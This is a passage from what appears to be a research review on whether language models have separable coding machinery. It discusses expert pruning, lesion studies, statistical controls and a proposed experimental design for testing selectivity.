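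The zeros may not reflect a loss of coding in particular. Lasby and colleagues formatted the programming examples as chats, with markers for the user's and the model's turns, but C4 consists of plain web pages. Calibrating on C4 could therefore have deleted experts that the model needs to answer in a chat at all. Lasby and colleagues report that most of the models calibrated on C4 failed to produce coherent output, which fits this explanation. The multiple-choice tests would not reveal such a failure because they require no writing.

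A GSM8K score for the models calibrated on C4 would have helped settle this, but Lasby and colleagues report only code and multiple-choice tests for them. Calibrating on ordinary conversations in the same chat format would be an even better comparison, because if coding then collapsed while the model still conversed normally, the format could not be the reason.

It is also unclear how well a model pruned for code retains its mathematical ability. Lasby and colleagues tested mathematics after calibrating on mathematics, and *OMP-MoE* (2026) did the same with another pruning method. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-30B scored 89.6% on HumanEval when calibrated on code, compared with 93.3% for the intact model. When calibrated on mathematics, it scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 89.1% for the intact model. Each of these pruned models was tested only on the subject that matched its calibration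 data, so the results don't show whether code and mathematics need different experts.

### Experts that serve code alone

One experiment does compare the two. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer, in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. For each of code, mathematics and science, they listed the 128 experts in each layer with the highest total router weight. They then deleted only the experts that appeared on one list but not on the other two. The table gives the scores in percent.

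| Experts deleted | LiveCodeBench (code) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| code only | 55.7 | 78.7 | 71.7 |
| mathematics only | 65.3 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| science only | 61.1 | 79.3 | 59.1 |

These results show the pattern of a double dissociation between coding and mathematics, which the studies of weights, neurons and heads lacked. Both tests require long, exact reasoning, so the contrast doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. The evidence isn't yet conclusive, because AIME has only 30 problems and the drop on LiveCodeBench is about 13 problems if the test had 167, as the scores suggest. Dong and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench itself to choose the code experts, so some of them may matter more for that kind of problem than for programming in general.

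The model kept 88% of its coding score without its code-only experts. Either most of its coding ability depends on experts also used for mathematics or science, or the router replaced the deleted experts with others that worked well.

Jha's results support the first explanation. He ranked experts by the ratio of their contribution on code to their contribution on general text, much as Pochinkov and Schoots ranked neurons, but he kept the highest-ranked half instead of removing it. This is close to an ideal test of whether coding has its own compartment. Qwen performed poorly, scoring 20.1% on HumanEval+, below the average for a random half. Gemma scored 64.0%, still far below the 89.0% it reached when Jha kept the experts with the highest total router weight on calibration data that was mostly code. Ranking by this ratio discards experts that contribute strongly to both code and general text,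 and coding evidently needs many of them. Bair and colleagues' models also performed poorly with only their task-specific heads.

### How much half a model can show

The successful pruning methods keep every expert that is useful for code, even those that other abilities rely on heavily. A model can therefore still code after losing half its experts, even if most of the remaining ones are general. Also, 30% of Jha's calibration data was general text, which would have protected some experts that code alone doesn't need.

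Large mixture-of-experts models can also lose many parameters and keep most of their performance. Dong and colleagues chose one half of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep for all their test domains, using a method that also weights tokens by how much the experts change them. The model's average over eight tests fell only from 67.2% to 61.5%, and its LiveCodeBench score from 63.3% to 57.6%. If the same half can preserve most of the model's performance in mathematics, science, medicine and code, then the fact that coding survives in half a model is only weak evidence that it relies on a separate set of parameters. The losses on other tests after pruning for code are more informative, because they show that the half chosen for code works poorly for some other abilities.

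Coding in Qwen also does not depend on one particular half of the experts. Jha found that REAP and router-based rankings agreed on only 56–64% of the experts to keep, when two random halves would agree on 50%. Yet the half chosen by total router weight scored 87.2% on HumanEval+, close to REAP's 89.6%. The experts common to both halves may account for most of the coding ability, but they are still around 30% of the total. In Gemma the choice of experts mattered much more, and REAP's half scored only 76.2%.

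Jha also checked whether the harshest pruning, which left only a quarter of Qwen's experts, had deleted experts needed for particular problems. He compared the problems that the pruned model failed with those it solved. The intact model had relied on the deleted experts only about one percentage point more for the failed problems, measured by router weight, a difference that could be due to chance. Jha concludes that the damage is a diffuse loss of capacity.

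Fine-tuning repaired some of that loss. Jha trained this model on the intact model's answers to the calibration prompts, changing the router and the parts that every token uses while leaving the surviving experts unchanged. HumanEval+ rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, which recovered about half of the drop. Perplexity on general conversations fell from 30.9 to 9.4, much closer to the original 5.2. Some of that improvement may come from learning the style of the calibration data, but it suggests that parts of the model other than the deleted experts could also process general text.

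All of these methods leave the attention heads in place, so none tests whether coding has its own heads. They also favour separation in other ways. Routing lets a mixture-of-experts model process code and prose with different weights, and a model with many small experts can divide the work more finely than Mixtral, which has eight. Most of the lesion studies use dense models, which have no router. Siam and colleagues removed about a quarter of the weights from a 7B model that Alibaba had trained specially for code, and its HumanEval score still fell by half.

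## The controls a claim of selectivity needs

Removing parameters can sharply lower a coding score even if the model has no separate coding component. The removed parameters may matter for all text, or the coding test may be more fragile than the tests it is compared with. The model may also still be able to program but no longer format its answers as the evaluation software requires. Each explanation needs its own control, and the main coding studies all lack some of these controls.

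### Random sets and sets chosen on ordinary text

A matched random set contains the same number of parts as the targeted set, of the same type and size and from the same layers. Removing it shows how much harm to expect from removing any such set. If the HumanEval score falls as far as it did after the targeted removal, the parts chosen by the importance score matter no more for HumanEval than randomly chosen ones.

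Researchers cannot use a random control to distinguish parts that serve coding from parts that serve everything, such as super weights. For that, they also have to score the same parts on ordinary text. They can then drop from the code set any parts that also rank highly for prose, as Kum and colleagues did. They can also remove the top-ranked parts for prose in a separate trial and test whether the model can still program.

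### Selecting on some problems and testing on others

A search through many parts of a model is likely to turn up some that look important by luck. Suppose that switching off a harmless attention head changes whether the model solves ten of 100 coding problems, and that each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The chance that all ten changes are for the worse is 1 in 1,024. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so even if all of them were harmless, a search would on average find one whose removal seemed to make the model fail ten more problems. On new problems, removing that head would on average make no difference to the score.

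Bair and colleagues used 100 MBPP problems to search for the parameters to remove, then reported scores on the full benchmark, which seems to include those 100. Their HumanEval results don't have this overlap. Kim and colleagues separated selection from testing further by scoring weights on ten programming languages other than Python.

Random sets are also an unfair comparison, because they were not chosen by a search for the heads whose removal does the most harm. One remedy is to shuffle the recorded accuracies among the runs, so that they no longer correspond to the heads that were turned off, and then use the same search to pick five heads. The harm from turning off those five heads, measured on fresh problems, is a baseline for what the search produces when the accuracies carry no information about the heads.

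### General tests that a damaged model could fail

High multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that a model can write text of any kind. In the conference version of their paper, Bair and colleagues list a head in Qwen2.5 14B, L0H27, whose removal lowered the average of the two code tests by 44.5 points and the average of the four multiple-choice tests by only 1.9. On those figures, it would be the most selective code head in the study. But Bair and colleagues class it as a universal head, only because its removal also lowered the average of two mathematics tests by 19.7 points.

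The comparison therefore needs tests without code that demand written answers, such as GSM8K, open factual questions and written explanations.

Guessing can distort the comparison enough to reverse it. After their smallest removal from CodeLlama 7B, Kim and colleagues report that the coding score fell by 74% and the average general score by 26%. The retained fractions tell a different story. The model kept 0.26 of its score on HumanEval, 0.24 on WinoGrande, 0.10 on GSM8K and nothing on MMLU, where it scored 24.6%. Only HellaSwag, at 0.47, held up clearly better than coding. (The HumanEval figure probably flatters the damaged model, if Kim and colleagues counted the best of many attempts.)

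Kim and colleagues' general average also includes TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. CodeLlama's TruthfulQA score rose from 39.2% to 51.5% after the largest removal, which reduced its GSM8K and HumanEval scores to zero. A test should not count towards general ability if a broken model does better on it than an intact one. Largely because of TruthfulQA, the general average was slightly higher after they zeroed 0.09% of the weights than after they zeroed 0.01%.

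### Several amounts of damage, several replacement values, several models

The gap between two test scores depends on how many parameters are removed, so researchers should increase the number in steps and plot a curve for each ability. If coding has its own component, the code score should fall most of the way to zero over some range of removals while scores on comparable tests barely change.

Kim and colleagues tried removing four different amounts of weights, and no range appears in which coding is impaired and general language ability is spared. In Llama 3.1 8B, the retained fractions were 0.21 for HumanEval and 0.40 for MMLU after the smallest removal, and both fell to 0.10 when the researchers zeroed four times as many weights.

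A study can test whether the harm came from the replacement value by using mean ablation as well as zero ablation. Bair and colleagues did this for their mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing the heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, while the general average fell by one point either way. The gentler method, mean ablation, therefore caused about nine-tenths of the drop that zeroing did.

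It is better to average over a mixture of code and prose, because an average over programs alone still carries the information that the text is a program. Pochinkov and Schoots used averages from general text in some early tests on attention neurons and report that the method did not work well.

A single weight has the same value whatever the text, so the question doesn't arise in this form for single weights. Kim and colleagues defend setting weights to zero by arguing that other values could introduce uncontrolled variance. Shuffling the selected weights among themselves would be a reasonable second method, because it keeps their sizes but destroys the arrangement that training produced.

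Repeating the experiment on several models guards against quirks of one training run or evaluation setup. Kim and colleagues used only Llama models to keep the architecture constant. This makes their three models easier to compare, but the result could still be specific to Llama.

### Lost ability or lost output format

A coding benchmark returns only a pass or a fail for each attempt, and very different failures produce the same score. The cheapest remedy is to read the output. Researchers can sort the damaged model's failures into four groups:

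- The answer contains no program, for instance because the model repeats itself or writes only prose.
- The answer contains a program, but the evaluation software extracts it wrongly.
- The program has invalid syntax and won't run.
- The program runs and gives wrong results.

Only failures in the last group are good evidence that the model has become worse at solving programming problems, and even these can come from a single wrong symbol. If most failures fall into the third group, the removal may have damaged only the model's syntax. Changes in the type of failure as the damage increases are also evidence. If the model first writes wrong programs and only later writes gibberish, it lost some other ability before it lost the ability to write.

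Extraction errors are easy to fix. Researchers can change the extraction software to accept comments, formatting marks and text before or after the program, then rescore the intact and damaged models. If the gap between their scores closes, the removal mainly changed the layout of the answers. The Qwen models' coding scores in Bair and colleagues' study looked odd even before the removal, and this check would settle the doubt about them.

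A related possibility is that the model no longer recognises the task in the prompt. Researchers can test this by trying three or four differently worded prompts, or by supplying the first few lines of a correct solution. If the model can finish the program from those lines, it has probably kept much of its coding ability but lost the ability to start a solution.

If the model can still explain an algorithm in English after the parameters are removed, it has kept some knowledge of programming. A failure to explain the algorithm is harder to interpret, because the removal may have damaged the model's English.

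### Whether brief retraining brings coding back

Pochinkov and Schoots suggested a retraining test but found that it required too many computing resources. Researchers who study how to make models forget particular data call this test the anamnesis index. LoRA greatly reduces the resources such training requires, as Siam and colleagues' repair of their pruned code models illustrates.

Their result and Jha's show that about half of a lost coding score can return. Neither is much evidence about a coding component, because both groups had removed the parts that seemed least useful for code. The informative experiment would be to remove the parts most important for code, keep them at zero throughout retraining and count the steps to recovery.

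If further training restores the model's HumanEval score, the interpretation depends on the training data. Conversations without code can restore the habit of answering in the expected format but can't teach programming, so if they restore the score, the removal had damaged the model's ability to answer in that format. If only programs restore it, the number of training steps should be compared with the number needed by a second copy of the model, in which random damage has lowered HumanEval by the same amount. A much slower recovery after the targeted removal would suggest that the removed parameters held something that other parameters could not easily replace.

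Fast recovery is more ambiguous. The knowledge may have survived in the rest of the network, or the remaining parts may take over quickly. In either case, the removed parts were not the only ones that could support programming.

### How large a difference has to be

If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 3.8 points for a score of 60% on HumanEval's 164 problems, and about 0.4 points for a score of 68% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. A five-point fall could therefore be due to chance on HumanEval, but almost certainly would not be on MMLU. Adding the 500 test problems of MBPP to HumanEval lowers the standard error of a combined 60% score to 1.9 points.

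Comparing the models' answers problem by problem is more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose the intact model solves 98 HumanEval problems and the damaged model solves 86, a fall of 7.3 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. But both models attempted the same problems. Suppose the damaged model failed 16 that the intact model solved, and solved four that the intact model failed. Only these 20 problems contribute to the difference in scores, and the standard error drops to 2.7 points. If the damage had no effect on coding, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time.

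The number of changed answers matters as much as the difference between the totals. If the damaged model had failed 36 problems that the original model solved, and solved 24 that the original failed, the score would again have fallen by 7.3 points, but the standard error of that fall would be 4.7 points. Readers can't tell from published scores which case applies, so studies should publish the result for each problem.

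The choice of random parts is the other source of chance, and addressing it takes more random sets rather than more problems. If the targeted set were no different from 19 random ones, it would do the most harm of the 20 only 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. With three random sets, it would do the most harm 25% of the time, so even the clearest result would be weak evidence.

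### The net effect

A single number can combine the targeted removal with its random control:

net effect = (code loss − general loss) after targeted removal − (code loss − general loss) after matched random removal

The second bracket measures how far the tests drift apart under damage that has nothing to do with code. Bair and colleagues report the necessary figures for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the code heads lowered MBPP by 11.7 points and the average of the four general tests by 0.7. Removing five random heads lowered MBPP by 1.15 points and the general average by 1.07. The net effect is

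(11.7 − 0.7) − (1.15 − 1.07) ≈ 10.9 points.

Measured in retained fractions instead of points, the net effect is about 0.19, so the model lost roughly a fifth of its coding ability beyond what random damage and general harm explain. If each average comes from three draws, the standard error of the 10.9-point net effect is about three points, which is too small to account for the effect.

Random damage affected the tests almost equally in this case, and the correction made almost no difference, but it can matter much more. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the feed-forward neurons that hold the names of company chief executives. They selected the neurons whose incoming weights most resembled the model's representation of the word "CEO". The control task was naming national capitals, which, like naming chief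 executives, requires a short written answer.

| Model, with 2% of neurons removed | CEOs, targeted | Capitals, targeted | CEOs, random | Capitals, random | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 7.2 | 100.0 | 86.6 | 98.1 | 81.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 13.6 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 37.1 |

In GPT-NeoX-20B, the targeted removal left the two scores 57.2 points apart, but random removal alone opened a gap of 20.1 points, because the model's knowledge of chief executives is more easily damaged than its knowledge of capitals. The net effect is therefore 37.1 points, less than half that in OPT-6.7B. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also report the spread across random sets for the smaller models. In OPT-6.7B it was 4.5 points on the CEO task, far too small to explain an effect of 81 points.

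Any flaw in the general tests carries over to the net effect. For L0H27, the universal head in Qwen2.5 14B, the gap between code and multiple-choice scores is 42.6 points, and subtracting a random control as mild as Llama's would leave nearly all of it. Mathematics would be a better comparison. Removing random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so random removal damaged mathematics more than MBPP. The only figure missing from this comparison is the code heads' effect on GSM8K.

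The other weakness is that removing a random set of the same size usually does much less harm than removing the targeted set. Severe damage can open a gap between coding and general scores that mild damage does not, so a mild random control can underestimate the gap that severe general damage would cause. Researchers can correct for this by adding a second random control, in which they remove random parameters until the score on a general test with written answers has fallen as far as it did after the targeted removal. If the code score is then much higher than after the targeted removal, neither the size of the removal nor the severity of the damage explains the difference.

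### What the main studies checked

The table compares four studies that removed parts chosen for code. For Kim and colleagues, it refers to the preprint.

| Control | Kim and colleagues | Pochinkov and Schoots | Bair and colleagues | Kum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random sets | not reported | partly done | partly done | partly done |
| Comparison with ordinary text when choosing parts | not reported | done | partly done | done |
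| Separate data for selection and testing | done | not reported | partly done | done |
| General test with the same kind of answer as the code test | done | done | not reported | done |
| Several amounts of damage | done | done | partly done | done |
| Mean as well as zero ablation | does not apply | partly done | partly done | does not apply |
| Several model families | partly done | done | done | done |

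Pochinkov and Schoots show their random control only in charts, Bair and colleagues ran theirs on only one model, and Kum and colleagues matched theirs carefully but drew only one control set for each code set. Bair and colleagues count as having partly compared their heads with ordinary text because they filtered out the universal heads. Pochinkov and Schoots meet the fourth requirement because they tested single-token predictions on both code and prose. Overall, Kum and colleagues meet the requirements best, which fits the impression that their study is the strongest evidence for selectivity in a dense model.

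### Why a double dissociation doesn't prove separate modules

As experiments on much simpler systems show, a double dissociation between coding and mathematics would not prove that the model has a separate module for each, even in a study that passed every check described so far.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, simulated reading disorders with a small neural network. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning through feed-forward connections and recurrent ones, which pass activity back round a loop. Concrete words such as "table" had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the recurrent connections and less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, even though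 both sets of connections handled every word. Code and mathematics could likewise use the same parts of a language model to different degrees.

An apparent double dissociation may also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that those in its network, which has a single route and a single mechanism, are only the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage affects coding and mathematics equally on average, and the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of five points. Among 200 random lesions, about five will harm coding at least ten points more than mathematics, and about five will do the opposite. An experimenter who reported one of each would seem to have found a double dissociation.

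Even a repeatable effect can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated an old computer chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. But each transistor performs a small logical operation that any program might use, and only one of the three games tested happened to fail without it. Similarly, an attention head that seems to serve only code in a study's half-dozen tests may also serve tasks that the study didn't test.

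Knowing where damage impairs an ability also doesn't show where to edit the model to change that ability. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), cited by Bair and colleagues, found that where a standard method located a fact did not predict the best place to edit it. A developer who wants to remove coding from a model should therefore test the removal itself rather than rely on localization.

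### What defenders of lesion evidence reply

Most of these objections target the claim that a double dissociation proves modularity. A defender can give up that claim and still treat lesion results as ordinary evidence for whichever explanation predicts them best. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater doubts that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can reliably uncover cognitive structure, but he also holds that each case should be considered on its merits and alongside other evidence. On that view, a well-controlled lesion study can still be useful.

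Plaut's network supports the defenders in one respect, because the lesions correctly revealed that its two sets of connections contributed differently to abstract and concrete words. It would still be a mistake to call them the abstract module and the concrete module. But such a difference may be all that matters to someone who wants to disable coding with little harm to mathematics.

The bell-curve objection is easier to answer for language models than for patients, because an experimenter can repeat the same damage on fresh copies of a model as often as necessary. The experimenter can also choose the parameters in advance and compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing hundreds of random sets. An effect that comes from the tails of the bell curve will disappear when the model is tested on new problems. Answering the transistor problem requires testing the model on many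 more kinds of task.

Defenders can also argue that lesion studies miss real divisions when they remove the wrong units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this on small recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each pair of lesions with an index that is high when each lesion harms only its own task, and zero when there is no double dissociation.

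Removing the neurons most active in each task gave an index of 0.59 in networks of softplus neurons and 0.00 in networks of tanh neurons, although 30% of the tanh neurons were specialised for one task by the usual measure of activity. Saha and colleagues then looked for directions in the networks' activity, each a weighted mixture of many neurons. Removing the directions found for each task raised the tanh index to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles to each other, and to 0.47 without that restriction.

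Coding may have separate machinery even if a study finds no coding neurons or coding heads, because that machinery may occupy directions that run across all of them. Removing the 30% of neurons that looked specialised by their activity revealed no separation, so methods that rank neurons by their activity on code may also select neurons whose removal doesn't impair coding selectively. Searching over directions is more flexible than choosing among neurons, so it can more easily fit the selection data by chance. Saha and colleagues tested their lesions on held-out data. For language models, they measured how well sentences with similar grammar or meaning cluster, not whether the model loses an ability, so a lesion study of coding along these lines remains to be done.

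### A complete test

The following experiment would combine the controls for one model. Every step uses methods that already exist.

1. Choose the tests, the amounts of damage and the smallest effect that would count, before removing anything. Confirm that the intact model's scores match published ones.
2. Score the parts on programs in several languages, on worked mathematics problems and on ordinary prose. Form a code set, a mathematics set and a prose set, and exclude from each the parts that rank highly for the other two.
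3. Test on problems that played no role in the selection. Use HumanEval and MBPP, the same problems in a second programming language, GSM8K, open factual questions, written explanations and a few multiple-choice tests.
4. Remove each set in five amounts, starting small enough to leave most scores intact. Where the parts allow it, use both zeros and averages.
5. For each set and amount, remove at least 19 matched random sets. Add the second random control, with enough damage to lower the factual questions as far as the targeted removal did.
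6. Calculate retained fractions and net effects, compare the answers problem by problem, and publish them.
7. Sort the failed programs by type, then rescore them with more tolerant software and repeat the test with different prompts.
8. Retrain the damaged model briefly, first on conversations without code and then on programs, with the missing parts held at zero. Do the same for a randomly damaged copy with an equal coding loss.

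For one model, this means 30 targeted removals and 285 matched random ones. That is fewer than the 5,120 evaluations in Bair and colleagues' most thorough search, though each evaluation here is much longer. Repeating the experiment on two more model families would triple the compute.

The strongest evidence for a coding component would be that removing the code set eliminates most of the coding score in both programming languages and leaves GSM8K, factual answers and explanations nearly intact. Removing the mathematics set would have to eliminate most of the GSM8K score and leave coding nearly intact. Both effects should fall outside the range seen when random sets are removed, at several amounts of damage, and should recur in other model families. The model without the code set should write programs that run but give wrong results, and it should relearn coding more slowly than a randomly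 damaged copy.

If GSM8K scores fall as much as coding scores while factual answers and explanations hold up, coding and mathematics probably share the removed parts. If scores fall on every test that requires writing, the removal has damaged writing in general. If the coding score recovers after retraining on ordinary conversation, that suggests the model had lost the answer format. A drop only in Python suggests that the removed parts serve that one language. The strongest evidence against a separate coding component would be that the exclusions in the second step leave almost nothing in the code set, or that removing what remains harms coding no more than removing random parts. Either result would apply only to the kind of part removed, and coding might still be separable along directions that combine many neurons.
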